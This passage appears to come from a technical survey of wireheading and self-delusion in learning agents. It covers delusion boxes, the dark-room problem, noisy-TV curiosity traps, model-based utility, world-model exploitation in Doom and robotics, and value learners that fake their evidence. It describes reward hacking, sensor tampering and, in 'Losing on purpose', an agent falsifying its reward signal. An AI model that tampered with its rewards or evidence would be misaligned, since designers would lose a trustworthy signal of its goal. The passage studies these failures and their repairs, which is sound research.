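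Suppose that by looking at the world for a while, the agent would lose 30 correct predictions but could avoid any threat it found. If it thinks there is a 10% chance of a threat that would make it lose 500 correct predictions, staying blind has an expected loss of 50, so the agent should look. At 5%, the expected loss is 25, so it should stay blind. While blind, it receives no evidence that could correct the 5% estimate. An agent that already knew everything about its environment would not have this problem, and Ring and Orseau expected it to behave much like a survival agent.

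Lenat's program Eurisko got into a similar state without a delusion box. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, Lenat says the program changed its own rules so that "making no errors at all" counted as much as making productive discoveries. It then did nothing for the rest of the night, because doing nothing produced no errors.

### The dark-room problem

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of the brain, the free-energy principle, has met a similar objection. Friston proposes that living things act to minimise surprise, which here means the improbability of their sensations under their own model of the world. If the model gives a sensation probability p, its surprise is −log₂ p bits. Free energy is an upper bound on surprise. Critics ask why, if the theory is right, animals do not find a dark, unchanging room and stay there.

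In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), the physicist Friston, the information theorist Christopher Thornton and the philosopher Andy Clark present the dispute as a conversation among themselves. Friston replies that a dark room can be monotonous and still surprising. The entropy of the sensations, H(s), measures only how varied they are, so it is zero in a completely dark room. Organisms minimise a different quantity, H(s | m), their average surprise relative to their model m.

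For example, suppose a person's model gives darkness a probability of 10% at any moment and light 90%. Each moment in the dark then has a surprise of 3.3 bits, compared with 0.15 bits in the light, so the person leaves the room. For a cave animal whose model gives darkness a probability of 99%, the surprise is about 0.01 bits in the dark and 6.6 bits in the light. Friston accepts that such animals are dark-room agents and that evolution has fitted them to live in the dark.

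Thornton objects that this explanation risks being circular. A spectator who expects football and sees the players running round the edge of the pitch can reduce the surprise by deciding it is an athletics meeting. That helps only if the new interpretation is right, and the principle is supposed to explain how the spectator arrives at it. The principle fits anything an organism might do if theorists can attribute any model to it, and predicts the dark room if they attribute none. Friston answers that evolution and learning also shape the models by minimising surprise, and that the tautology is deliberate, like the one in natural selection. Clark accepts much of this but worries that the principle is "a little bit too accommodating", because it is compatible with so many ways of life.

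Later defenders have mostly repeated or refined Friston's answer. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) adds prior preferences to the model, so that a human, though perhaps not a bat, avoids long periods in the dark. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) separates why organisms avoid impoverished surroundings from why they actively explore. An expectation of light explains why someone leaves a dark room, but not why they would open an unfamiliar door in a bright one. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has since restated the dark-room objection. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of a book on the theory, quotes him and gives much the same reply as Friston.

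This reply does not apply to Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent. The agent's initial beliefs favour short programs and do not make blank images permanently improbable, so after enough blank images it will expect more of them. A person's expectation of light and food can make them leave the dark only if it survives a long stay there, so it works more like a goal than an ordinary prediction.

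The reply also does not address the delusion box. Friston and colleagues say that average surprise depends only on sensations and the model that explains them. A box that supplied convincing sensations of daylight and food would therefore reduce surprise as much as real daylight and food would. An animal that lived on such sensations would starve, and natural selection would work against animals like it. An artificial agent does not have this evolutionary history, so its designers would need some other way to keep it out of the box.

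### Survival as a means to learning

An agent can also have the opposite goal and look for surprises. In Statement 7, Ring and Orseau argue that this knowledge-seeking agent does not reduce to a survival agent. They consider a simplified agent whose utility is 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. If the environment replaced it with a simpleton that received only predictable zeros, there would be no more surprises, so the agent has to protect its code. It also has to find something new, because it may predict everything correctly in familiar surroundings, and exploring may be dangerous. Ring and Orseau expected the threat of death to make the agent "somewhat more timorous".

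Experiments with much simpler programs have produced a comparable result. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, without giving them the game score. Each agent was rewarded for its own prediction error, so it received more reward when it predicted the result of an action less accurately. The researchers also removed the signal that marks the end of a game, so that death was just another event. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well.

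### Noise and the channel-changing television

A reward for prediction error does not distinguish between what the agent has not yet learned and what nobody could learn. The 2011 knowledge-seeking agent had the same fault. Orseau and colleagues corrected it by rewarding the agent for reducing its uncertainty instead.

In the following example, an agent starts with two equally likely hypotheses and can make one of three observations.

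| Observation | Surprise | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| A test that always identifies the true hypothesis | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A test that points to the true hypothesis 90% of the time | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| One of 1,000 equally likely patterns of static | 10 bits | 0 bits |

A surprise-maximising agent watches the static and has no preference between the tests. Orseau and colleagues' agent prefers the reliable test, will accept the unreliable one, and ignores the static. It can learn from a noisy instrument and does not avoid randomness as such.

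*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compared such agents in a maze of 10 × 10 squares, averaging over 50 runs. One square contained a dispenser that gave a reward at random, 75% of the time. In one version, the agents knew the layout and only had to find the dispenser. After finding it they had nothing left to learn, but its rewards remained unpredictable, so the two surprise-seeking agents stayed to watch. The uncertainty-reducing agent wandered at random and explored slightly more of the maze. When the agents also had to learn the layout, the uncertainty-reducing agent explored considerably more than the others. The behaviour matched the theory's predictions, although the mazes were small and the agents planned only six steps ahead.

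Burda and colleagues tested the same weakness in neural networks. They built a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the room farthest from the start and 0 otherwise. With only that reward, the agent never found the goal. With an added reward for prediction error, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and let the agent switch it to a random channel. Learning slowed "drastically", although some agents did reach the goal consistently after enough training.

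One of the two methods they tested should have had some protection against noise. It predicted only those features of an image that help to identify the agent's last action, so it tended to ignore things the agent could not affect. This would cover static on a distant screen, but not a television that the agent controls with a remote. The agent's observations of the television are accurate, so this is reward hacking and not self-delusion in the strict sense. However, the remote control gives the agent a source of observations that it can produce at will but cannot predict, which Ring and Orseau's delusion box did not.

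According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the problem appeared soon after Jürgen Schmidhuber first used prediction error as a curiosity reward in 1991. The first remedy, also from 1991, was to reward the agent for reducing its prediction errors over time. An agent watching static makes large errors but never improves, so it soon has no reason to keep watching. This remedy is similar to rewarding a reduction in uncertainty, and it requires no list of hypotheses.

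The free-energy principle, which critics said would lead an agent to seek out a dark room, has supplied another remedy. *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (2024) describes simulated mazes with "curiosity traps", such as walls that change at random. Agents rewarded for prediction error did significantly worse with the traps present, and some went round in circles, fixated on the changing walls. The traps did not harm agents that instead received a reward called hidden state curiosity, which is derived from the free-energy principle.

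The noisy television was still a test for new methods in 2026. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a grid of 30 × 30 squares, half of which show a fresh random pattern of 200 bits on every visit. The best possible prediction of such a pattern has an average error of about 7.07. After 35,000 steps, the researchers measured how well each agent's model predicted the other half of the grid, where the patterns are learnable. The average error over five runs was 7.11 with Schmidhuber's 1991 reward for raw error, no better than for pure noise, and 2.94 with his 1991 reward for improvement. This is consistent with the first reward keeping an agent among the random squares and the second letting it leave. However, an error of 2.94 on fully learnable patterns shows that resisting the noise is not enough to make an agent learn efficiently.

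### Would an agent that only seeks knowledge be useful?

Ring and Orseau recommended the knowledge-seeking agent partly because it behaves "in accordance with its design", which is a weaker property than doing what people want. For example, in one maze used by Aslanides and colleagues, the uncertainty-reducing agent found the dispenser after about 36 steps but ignored the rewards and kept exploring. By step 440 it had seen more than 90% of the maze.

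In the Atari experiments, curious agents that never saw the score still outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the games when they used the better of the two methods. In some games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, they did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often matched the score because game designers guide players by rewarding them for reaching new things. Most of the world isn't designed to reward exploration, so curiosity and reward are likely to match less reliably outside games.

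The agent also values information only by its amount, so one bit about the grain of a table counts as much as one bit about the cause of a disease. It may even learn most by breaking something and observing the result. Orseau and colleagues showed that their agent avoids inescapable traps, but this behaviour protects the agent's own opportunities to learn. It protects other people's property only if the agent can learn more from that property intact.

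One compromise is to have the agent seek knowledge as a means to some other goal. Aslanides and colleagues describe such an agent, BayesExp, which explores for a while whenever it expects to learn more than a set threshold, and otherwise maximises reward. The bursts of exploration correct AIXI's tendency to stop exploring too soon, and the reward gives people a way to direct the agent. But exploring also makes the agent more likely to discover a delusion box, and between bursts it has a strong incentive to use one because it is maximising reward.

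## Computing utility from a learned model of the world (2012 onwards)

Knowledge-seeking agents mostly avoid the delusion box, but few people want an agent that only explores. Hibbard looked for a solution that would let designers choose the goal. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, whose final version appeared in 2012, he proposed that the agent first learn a model of the world from its actions and observations, then calculate utility from the state of that model.

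Hibbard took the idea from his own motives. As he wrote, he could neither see nor hear his dogs, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged from his mental picture of them that they were reasonably happy. Watching a film would change what he saw without changing this judgement, because he knew that films are make-believe.

### From history to model to utility

A model here is a program, q, which may include random steps. After a history h, the agent adopts the program that maximises

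P(h | q) · ρ(q)

The first factor is the probability that q would produce the observations in h, given the agent's actions. The second factor is the program's initial weight, 2^(−|q|), which favours short programs, as AIXI does. Suppose the observations so far are 1, 0, 1. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 gives this sequence a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128, and a program that outputs 1 half the time gives it 0.125. If the second program is ten bits shorter, it has about 1,000 times the initial weight, so the agent adopts it. After 100 observations, of which 80 are 1s, the first program gives the sequence more than 200 million times the probability that the second does, so the agent switches to the first.

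AIXI averages over every program that fits its observations, whereas Hibbard's agent keeps only the most probable one. Using a single model gives the goal something definite to refer to, but the agent then ignores other models that were nearly as probable.

Utility is an average over what may have happened in the model:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Here z is one possible sequence of the model's hidden states, and u_q(h, z) is the utility the goal assigns if that sequence occurred. For example, suppose the chess agent has rewired its sensor and then plays a game that it has a 0.6 chance of winning. The sensor reads 1, but since the history includes the rewiring, the reading is no evidence of a win. The model still assigns probability 0.6 to a win and 0.4 to a loss, so the agent's utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. With an intact sensor, the expected utility would be the same.

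Hibbard stresses that the utility function must consider actions as well as observations. If the agent could not use its record of the rewiring, a reading of 1 would look like success.

### Two worked examples

Hibbard tested the idea on two very simple worlds. In each, the agent learns a model during a training period and then switches to a utility function based on that model.

The first world contains three true-or-false variables, s, r and v, and the agent can see s and v but not r. At each step, v takes the old value of r, and r takes the old value of s. The new s is true if exactly one of the old r and v was true, except that it is reversed with 1% probability. The agent guesses r at every step and gets a utility of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. It can also overwrite both of its observations with any values, so it has a delusion box.

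While the agent watches the world, it can always guess correctly, because r is the previous value of s. If it blinds itself, it has to calculate s from the rules, and missing a reversal can make its later guesses wrong. The chance that no reversal has occurred after n unseen steps is 0.99^n, which is about 0.90 after ten steps and 0.50 after 69.

The guesses are more accurate than this, because a reversal changes only four in every seven later values and two reversals can cancel out. They would be right about 94% of the time after ten unseen steps and 72% after 69. In the long run, accuracy falls to 50%, no better than chance. The agent's model predicts this decline, and Hibbard proves that the agent will therefore not alter its observations.

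The agent has to discover r for itself. The two visible variables have only four combinations, yet their pattern repeats every seven steps, so it must also depend on something the agent can't observe. If the agent switches the delusion box on for a few steps and then off again, the pattern usually resumes at the point it would have reached anyway, which shows that the world has a state separate from the observations. Hibbard wrote a short program to try 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduced the pattern.

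In the second world, the agent can see its target directly. A variable s takes a new random value every fourth step and keeps it in between, and the agent's utility is 1 whenever it has predicted s one step ahead. An agent that watches s is certain of three predictions in four and has an even chance with the other, so its average utility is

3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.875

An agent that keeps the delusion box on misses every new value, so its average utility falls to 0.5. If utility instead counted correct predictions of the agent's own readings, as it does for Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent, keeping the box on would raise it.

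| Utility counts correct predictions of | Box off | Box always on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reading | 0.875 | 1 |
| The variable s | 0.875 | 0.5 |

Hibbard's figure of 0.5 is for an agent that never switches the box off. An agent can predict s as well as possible by looking only once every four steps, just after the value changes, and could use the box for the other three without losing any utility. In this world, the model-based utility function removes the agent's reason to use the box but does not always give it a reason to avoid the box.

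### How far the examples generalise

Hibbard acknowledged that he had given examples, not a proof about a broad class of agents. His general argument is that an agent needs accurate estimates of the hidden state to get high utility, and must keep observing the world to have them. This holds when the agent has to match its actions to the hidden state, as in both examples, but not for every goal. Suppose a medical agent's utility is the number of healthy patients. Looking at the patients does not by itself raise the number it expects to be healthy, so it helps only if it leads to better treatment. If the agent can do nothing more for them, blinding itself does not lower its expected utility.

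Observation also loses its value in a deterministic world that the agent has fully learned. Without the 1% chance of a reversal, the agent in the first world could blind itself and keep guessing correctly forever. It would have no reason to avoid the box or to use it.

The agent also needs an accurate model. In his 2013 note, Hibbard replied that an agent with a poor model would have much simpler problems than wireheading. He gave the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. Finding a good model is difficult because no known algorithm always finds the most probable program, so practical agents must approximate it.

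### When the sensor is part of the state

Everitt and Hutter gave a more general argument in 2016, for an agent that takes a single action. They divide the state of the world into the true state, x, which they call the "inner state", and the sensor function, d, from their chess example. If B is the agent's probability for each outcome, the value of an action a is

V(a) = Σ B(x, d | a) · u(x, d), summed over all x and d

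If utility depends only on the true state, u(x, d) is the same for every d. The probabilities of the different sensor functions then add up, leaving

V(a) = Σ B(x | a) · u(x), summed over all x

The formula no longer includes the sensor, so two actions with the same effect on the board have the same value, whatever they do to the sensor. The agent therefore has no incentive to delude itself.

The proof is short because its assumption does most of the work. Everitt and Hutter show this with a utility function that depends on the state and still favours delusion. It takes the judge's reward for the true state and applies the sensor function to it:

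u(x, d) = d(j(x))

Suppose the agent has a 0.6 chance of winning, and the judge's reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. With an accurate sensor, the expected utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. If the agent changes the sensor so that d always returns 1, its utility is 1 in every state. The agent has an accurate model and knows it has altered the sensor, but its goal is defined by the sensor's output.

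The same ambiguity can arise in Hibbard's second world. He specifies the goal as matching "the environment variable that is observed", by which he means s. But while the box is off, s and the agent's reading are always equal. An agent that had never tried the box in training would have no evidence that they were different things, and its goal might come to refer to the reading instead of s. Hibbard's agent does try the box and sees that s keeps its value while the reading changes.

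Everitt and Hutter also considered goals that depend slightly on the sensor. If altering the sensor can change utility by at most ε, the agent can gain at most ε by doing so. With an ε of 0.01, a chess agent with a utility of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise would never give up more than one percentage point of its chance of winning to alter the sensor.

A designer can keep ε small by dividing the description of the world into many short, overlapping stretches, scoring each by the same rule and adding up the scores. The sensor occupies only a few of these stretches, so altering it has little effect on the total. This works only if the description is laid out like the world and the designer cares about every part of the world equally. Everitt and Hutter left open whether these conditions are plausible, and whether such a construction is needed at all.

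Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter privately that his functions were "different in spirit" from theirs. They replied that a similar argument seems to apply to both kinds of function, which is fair as far as incentives go. One visible difference is that Everitt and Hutter begin with a state already divided into sensor and world, whereas Hibbard's agent has to learn that division, and its goal can become attached to the wrong thing as it learns.

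### General goals for a universal agent

A more basic problem is that some utility functions have no best strategy when an agent acts forever. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter describe an agent whose utility depends only on when it first presses a button. Its utility is 1 − 1/t if it first presses at step t, so pressing at step 10 gives 0.9 and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

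Wyeth and Hutter generalise AIXI to any utility function that is continuous, which rules out such cases. Continuity means that a long enough beginning of a history determines the utility of the whole to any desired precision. They prove that a best strategy exists for every such function. Hibbard's agent meets the condition because it gives steps in the distant future almost no weight. But the theorem applies to bad goals as well as good ones, including utility functions that reward delusion.

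The designer also has to decide how much utility to assign to a history that breaks off, because some of AIXI's programs stop producing observations. One interpretation is that the agent has died. If the agent collects rewards, it is natural to count only those received before the end. A goal about the world needs a different rule, since a medical agent's patients may stay healthy long after the agent has stopped observing them. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating what follows the end as unknown, and one way to do this is to assume the worst possible continuation.

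### Matching the goal to the model

A designer has to write the goal before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard's solution is to write a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", and have the agent look for something in its model that fits. The specification could include text, pictures or sound recordings. If nothing in the model fits, the agent fails or keeps learning to try to find a match. How easily it finds one depends on what the designer knows in advance. In chess, the designer can program the complete model and refer to its parts directly. In the physical world, a designer knows roughly what sort of things exist, and Hibbard thought this would be enough. If the designer knows nothing in advance, a model-based utility function is impossible.

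A goal that matches an agent's model of the world may stop matching if the agent replaces that model. Peter de Blanc (2011) examined this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. In his example, an agent trained in classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model that may not refer to atoms. The goal no longer has a clear meaning, and the agent cannot plan until the goal is redefined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things that exist in a model.

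An observation-based utility function avoids the crisis because the agent's possible inputs stay the same when its model changes. AIXI can replace one theory of physics with another and still read its reward. De Blanc still found this approach unsatisfactory, because the agent may manipulate the reward. Defining the goal in terms of the model instead of the inputs protects against delusion, but the goal's definition is then no longer stable when the model changes.

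De Blanc's remedy is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one, and then apply the original utility function. The translation, φ, gives a probability for each old state, and a second translation, written φ⁻¹, goes the other way. He looks for the pair that minimises

Σₐ D(T₁ᵃ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ᵃφ) + D(S₁ ‖ S₀φ) + Σₐ D(T₀ᵃ ‖ φT₁ᵃφ⁻¹) + D(S₀ ‖ S₁φ⁻¹)

The subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the old and new models. Tᵃ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state after action a, and S gives the probability of each observation in each state. D measures how badly the predictions on the right fit those on the left, and is zero if they agree. The first term tests whether the agent could predict the effect of an action by translating its state into the old model, working out the result there and translating back. The third term is the same test in the other direction,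 and the other two compare the observations.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the translation his program found, with a second goal added for comparison.

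| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is one step from the right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal translates perfectly because both models have a right end that looks and behaves the same. The other goal loses some precision. The middle cell has no counterpart in the shorter corridor, so the agent would get half its utility for standing two steps from the end.

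De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states and is impractical for large ones. Even for the corridor, his program found several different solutions, and he reported the best of ten runs. The method also assumes that the two models are similar enough for a translation to exist, as two corridors are. He did not attempt a translation between classical and quantum physics, which are much less alike.

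### Exploiting errors in a simulator

An agent with a well-matched goal can still choose badly if its model is wrong, because it searches for the plan the model rates highest. Suppose 1,000 plans are each worth 0.5, but the model mistakenly rates one of them at 1. An agent that maximises utility will choose that plan every time, whereas an agent that picked at random would choose it only one time in a thousand.

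Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, observed this kind of behaviour in a neural network. They used a scenario from the video game *Doom* in which monsters throw fireballs from across a room, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games played at random and trained a neural network to predict what happens next, including whether the player dies. They then trained an agent entirely inside this network, using it as a simulator of the game, and tested the agent in the real game.

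In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing during some games. It could also move in a way that extinguished fireballs as they began to form. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such strategies usually lead to situations unlike those in the training data, where the simulator is wrong. The agent could also read the simulator's hidden states, which they compare to letting a player read the game engine's memory.

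To fix this, they made the simulator less predictable by raising its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it selects among possible next events.

| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

In the real game, agents trained at the two lowest temperatures scored below the 210 that a player moving at random achieved. At a temperature of 1.15, the agent did better in the real game than in the simulator and easily passed the 750 needed to solve the task. At 1.30, the simulated game was so difficult that the agent learned less.

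*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the case as an agent learning to exploit a flaw in the world model. That description fits the extinguished fireballs better than it fits the score of 2,086. According to *World Models* (2018), a longer version of the study, the simulated monsters at the lowest temperature failed to fire whatever the agent did, so the agent did not need to find a trick there.

Exploiting a simulator is not self-delusion, because the *Doom* agent received accurate images in the real game but had learned the wrong way to play. But this kind of failure weakens Hibbard's repair, which relies on the model to predict what the agent would lose by deluding itself. If the model wrongly predicts that a plan will succeed, the agent may pursue that plan even though its sensors work normally. The agent can correct the model afterwards if it survives the mistake and keeps observing.

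### How accurate does a model have to be?

Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, studied whether a model could be imperfect but safe. They call a model exploitable if some policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real world. Their main theorem covers policies that can vary continuously, for example by taking an action 51% of the time instead of 50%. It shows that, except when every policy is equally good, the ranking of these policies in the model either matches their real-world ranking exactly or reverses at least one pair.

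The proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change raises the policy's value in the model and lowers it in the world, the old and new policies form a reversed pair. If no such change exists, all policies must rank the same in the model as in the world. The theorem still holds when the agent considers only nearly optimal policies, so better training does not avoid the problem.

A reversal may be too small to matter, however. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore calculated how far ahead an agent can plan without a reversal larger than some tolerance ε, when the reward at each step is between 0 and 1:

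H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

δ is the largest error in the model's probabilities for the next step, over all states and actions. H is the number of steps ahead an agent can plan if it gives gradually less weight to later rewards. With a tolerance of 1 and a largest error of 1%, H is (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps. Reducing the error to 0.01% raises H to 101 steps, so a model a hundred times as accurate allows planning only about nine times as far ahead.

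The formula is reassuring only if the model has no serious error anywhere. If the model gets one situation completely wrong, as when a monster that should fire never does, δ can be close to 1, and H is then about two steps at the same tolerance. Real agents may do much better because they may never encounter the worst error, but good average accuracy does not guarantee that they will.

### Robots trained in generated video

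By 2026, researchers were training robots inside networks that generate video of the predicted results of a robot's actions. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared generated videos of two-armed robot tasks with the outcomes in a physics simulator and found that existing video models often showed a failed grasp as a success. Further training on the effects of different actions reduced the average error in estimated success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points.

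This optimism arises partly because most training recordings show a task going well, as Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *GroundedDream*. A video model may also use its capacity on appearance rather than on the small area where the gripper touches an object. Liu and colleagues added failed attempts to the data and trained a second network to compare generated sequences with real ones that had the same starting point and actions. On four tasks with a real robot, training in the corrected simulator raised the success rate by 20 percentage points, while training in the uncorrected one still raised it by 8.

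*A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) reports a stricter test, in which the operator did not know which of two policies the robot was running. Over 200 trials each, the policy trained in the original simulator succeeded in 46% of trials, and the one trained in a repaired version of it succeeded in 76.5%. The largest gain, from 14% to 62%, was in a scene that required two steps in a row, which is consistent with errors building up over time.

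Another approach leaves the simulator alone and reduces the reward when its predictions look unreliable. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, trained a network to give each generated clip a score H between 0 and 1 for how far it is likely to depart from reality. They then multiplied the reward R by a factor:

adjusted reward = (1 − αH) · R

With α set to 1, a success worth 1 in a clip with an H of 0.4 counts as 0.6. In a standard set of simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 48.7% before training to 63.7%, compared with 60.9% for the best rival method. With a real robot, successes rose from 27 to 32 in 40 trials, but that is too few trials to establish much. The best value of α also varied between tasks, because errors mislead the agent if α is too low and the agent discards useful experience if α is too high.

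A simulator that starts out accurate can also become less reliable as the agent improves, because the agent's new policy leads it into new situations. The 2026 survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* describes a system that therefore adds the updated robot's attempts to the simulator's training data. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* traces the errors to gaps in the data and rewards an agent for visiting places where the simulator is likely to be wrong. Its simulator could adapt to an entirely new environment with as few as 50 real recordings. This method uses curiosity to repair the model, whereas Ring and Orseau considered curiosity as a goal in itself.

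Planning only a short way ahead also helps. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes an agent that replans at every step. In a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, its predicted rewards were close to those it received. This was a single task with a fairly accurate model, so it shows only that exploitation is avoidable in easy cases.

*Physical AI* (2026), another survey, recommends judging an agent by independent physical tests and not only by its success in its own simulator. It also warns that changing a model to maximise the reward it predicts would not necessarily make the model more accurate. An agent that could adjust its model this way would have something like an internal delusion box, because it could believe whatever gave it the most utility without touching its sensors. Hibbard's design avoids this by choosing the model only for how well it explains past observations and how short it is.

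These robots learn from a model, but they do not put Hibbard's proposal into practice. In the systems built by Liu and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, a separate network estimates from the generated images whether the task has succeeded. The reward therefore depends on how the scene looks, so a convincing picture of a cup on a shelf could produce as much reward as a real one. Hibbard's proposal would require finding the part of the video model that represents the cup's position and calculating utility from that part. Everitt and Hutter described the same difficulty for a chessboard represented somewhere in a neural network.

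## Learning a goal from evidence the agent can alter (2011 to 2021)

Hibbard's design needs a description of the goal that the agent can match to its model, and that description is hard to write for a goal as vague as making people happy. The alternative is to let the agent learn the goal from evidence, such as rewards, instructions or the behaviour of people around it. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, likens this to the way children learn values.

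Such an agent must predict most of people's values from a small sample, because people care about much more than they can show through their actions. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) makes this point and proposes inferring some values from others, much as someone might guess that a person who values health also values clean air. Further evidence can correct a wrong guess, but an agent that acts while it is still learning can also influence the evidence it receives.

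### An agent that is unsure of its goal

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, set out rules for an agent that has many candidate utility functions instead of one. It gives each candidate a probability, which changes as its history grows. The value of an action a is

V(a) = Σ P(h | a) · P(u | h) · u(h), summed over all histories h and candidates u

Here h is a complete history that might follow a, and P(h | a) is the probability of that history given a. P(u | h) is the probability that u is the right utility function, given that history. The agent therefore scores each possible future by the goals it would consider likely at the end of it.

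The LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* illustrates these rules with a drone that can take a sandwich to its owner's workplace or home. The drone assigns each destination a probability of 0.5 of being the right one. Delivering to the right place earns 1, delivering to the wrong place earns nothing, and the longer flight home subtracts 0.4. Flying straight to the workplace has an expected value of 0.5. Asking the owner first has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so the drone has a reason to ask.

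The drone could also send itself a message that says "workplace". If its rule for P(u | h) treats every message as genuine, the drone becomes certain that the workplace is right, and the forgery is worth 1. If the rule accounts for the drone having written the message, the probabilities stay at one half and the forgery is worth only 0.5. The designer therefore needs a rule that identifies faked evidence, which is hard for the same reason that listing every way of altering a sensor is hard.

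### Losing on purpose

Everitt and Hutter give an example of this with their chess agent, which now starts out unsure whether its designer wants it to win. It can bring about either a neutral position or a lost one, and it considers two utility functions.

| Candidate | Prior weight | Utility of the neutral position | Utility of the lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (the true one) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
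| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The judge's reward is the true utility of the position. The agent can choose both the position and the sensor function d. After reading the reward, the agent discards any candidate utility function that gives the position a different value.

If the agent loses with an accurate sensor, it reads −1 and learns that u₁ is right. If it loses with the sensor fixed at 1, only u₂ fits the reading, so the probability of u₂ rises from 1/3 to 1. Losing with the fixed sensor is therefore worth 0 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = 1, while the neutral position is worth 0 under both candidates, whatever the sensor shows. The agent therefore loses on purpose and fakes the evidence it was supposed to learn from.

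A reward maximiser would do the same, and Everitt and Hutter prove that the two agents are equivalent. The value of an action for the learning agent is

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s), summed over all s, r and u

B stands for the agent's beliefs about the next state s and the reward reading r, and C for its beliefs about the utility function. Once the agent has read r in state s, every surviving candidate gives s a value of exactly r. Their average is also r, however the agent weights them. Putting r in place of the sum over u leaves

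V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r, summed over all s and r

which is simply the expected reward. The agent has a belief about what its designer wants, but it can make that belief agree with any reading it chooses to produce. Everitt and Hutter point out that agents that learn from a person's actions or advice have the same weakness, because they too could alter what they observe.

### Comparing two predictions of the reward

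Everitt and Hutter's repair relies on the agent having two ways to predict its reward. B(r | s) is the probability of the reading, allowing for anything the agent has done to the sensor. C(r | s) is the total prior weight of the candidates that give state s the value r. The designer sets up these beliefs so that they agree whenever the sensor is accurate. The agent may then take an action only if, for every reward and every state the action might lead to,

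B(r | s) = C(r | s)

In the lost position, C assigns a probability of 2/3 to a reward of −1 and 1/3 to a reward of 1. If the agent has fixed the sensor at 1, B assigns a probability of 1 to a reward of 1. The two predictions disagree, so the constraint rules this action out. The constraint still allows the agent to lose with an accurate sensor, but the expected value of doing so is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. The neutral position has a value of 0, so the agent no longer loses on purpose.

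The general proof uses Bayes' theorem, which gives the agent's belief in u after a reward r:

C(u | s, r) = C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s)

Multiplying this by B(r | s) and adding up over all rewards gives the belief in u that the agent expects to have afterwards. For a permitted action, B(r | s) cancels C(r | s). Since u assigns exactly one value to s, the remaining terms add up to C(u). The expected belief therefore equals the present one, and the value of the action becomes

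V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s), summed over all s and u

The reward has dropped out of the formula, so the agent gains nothing by falsifying it.

This constraint, which is closely related to Armstrong's principle of conservation of expected ethics, still allows the agent to learn. In Everitt and Hutter's analogy, deciding to look in the fridge should not change a person's belief about whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. Looking in the fridge while holding up a picture of milk would break the rule, because the person knows in advance that they will see milk.

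A designer could instead build an agent that maximises the last formula directly, but it would never learn if the weights C(u) were fixed. If the weights changed after each reward, the agent's goal would change slightly at each step, which would give it a reason to prevent its own learning.

### What the repair needs

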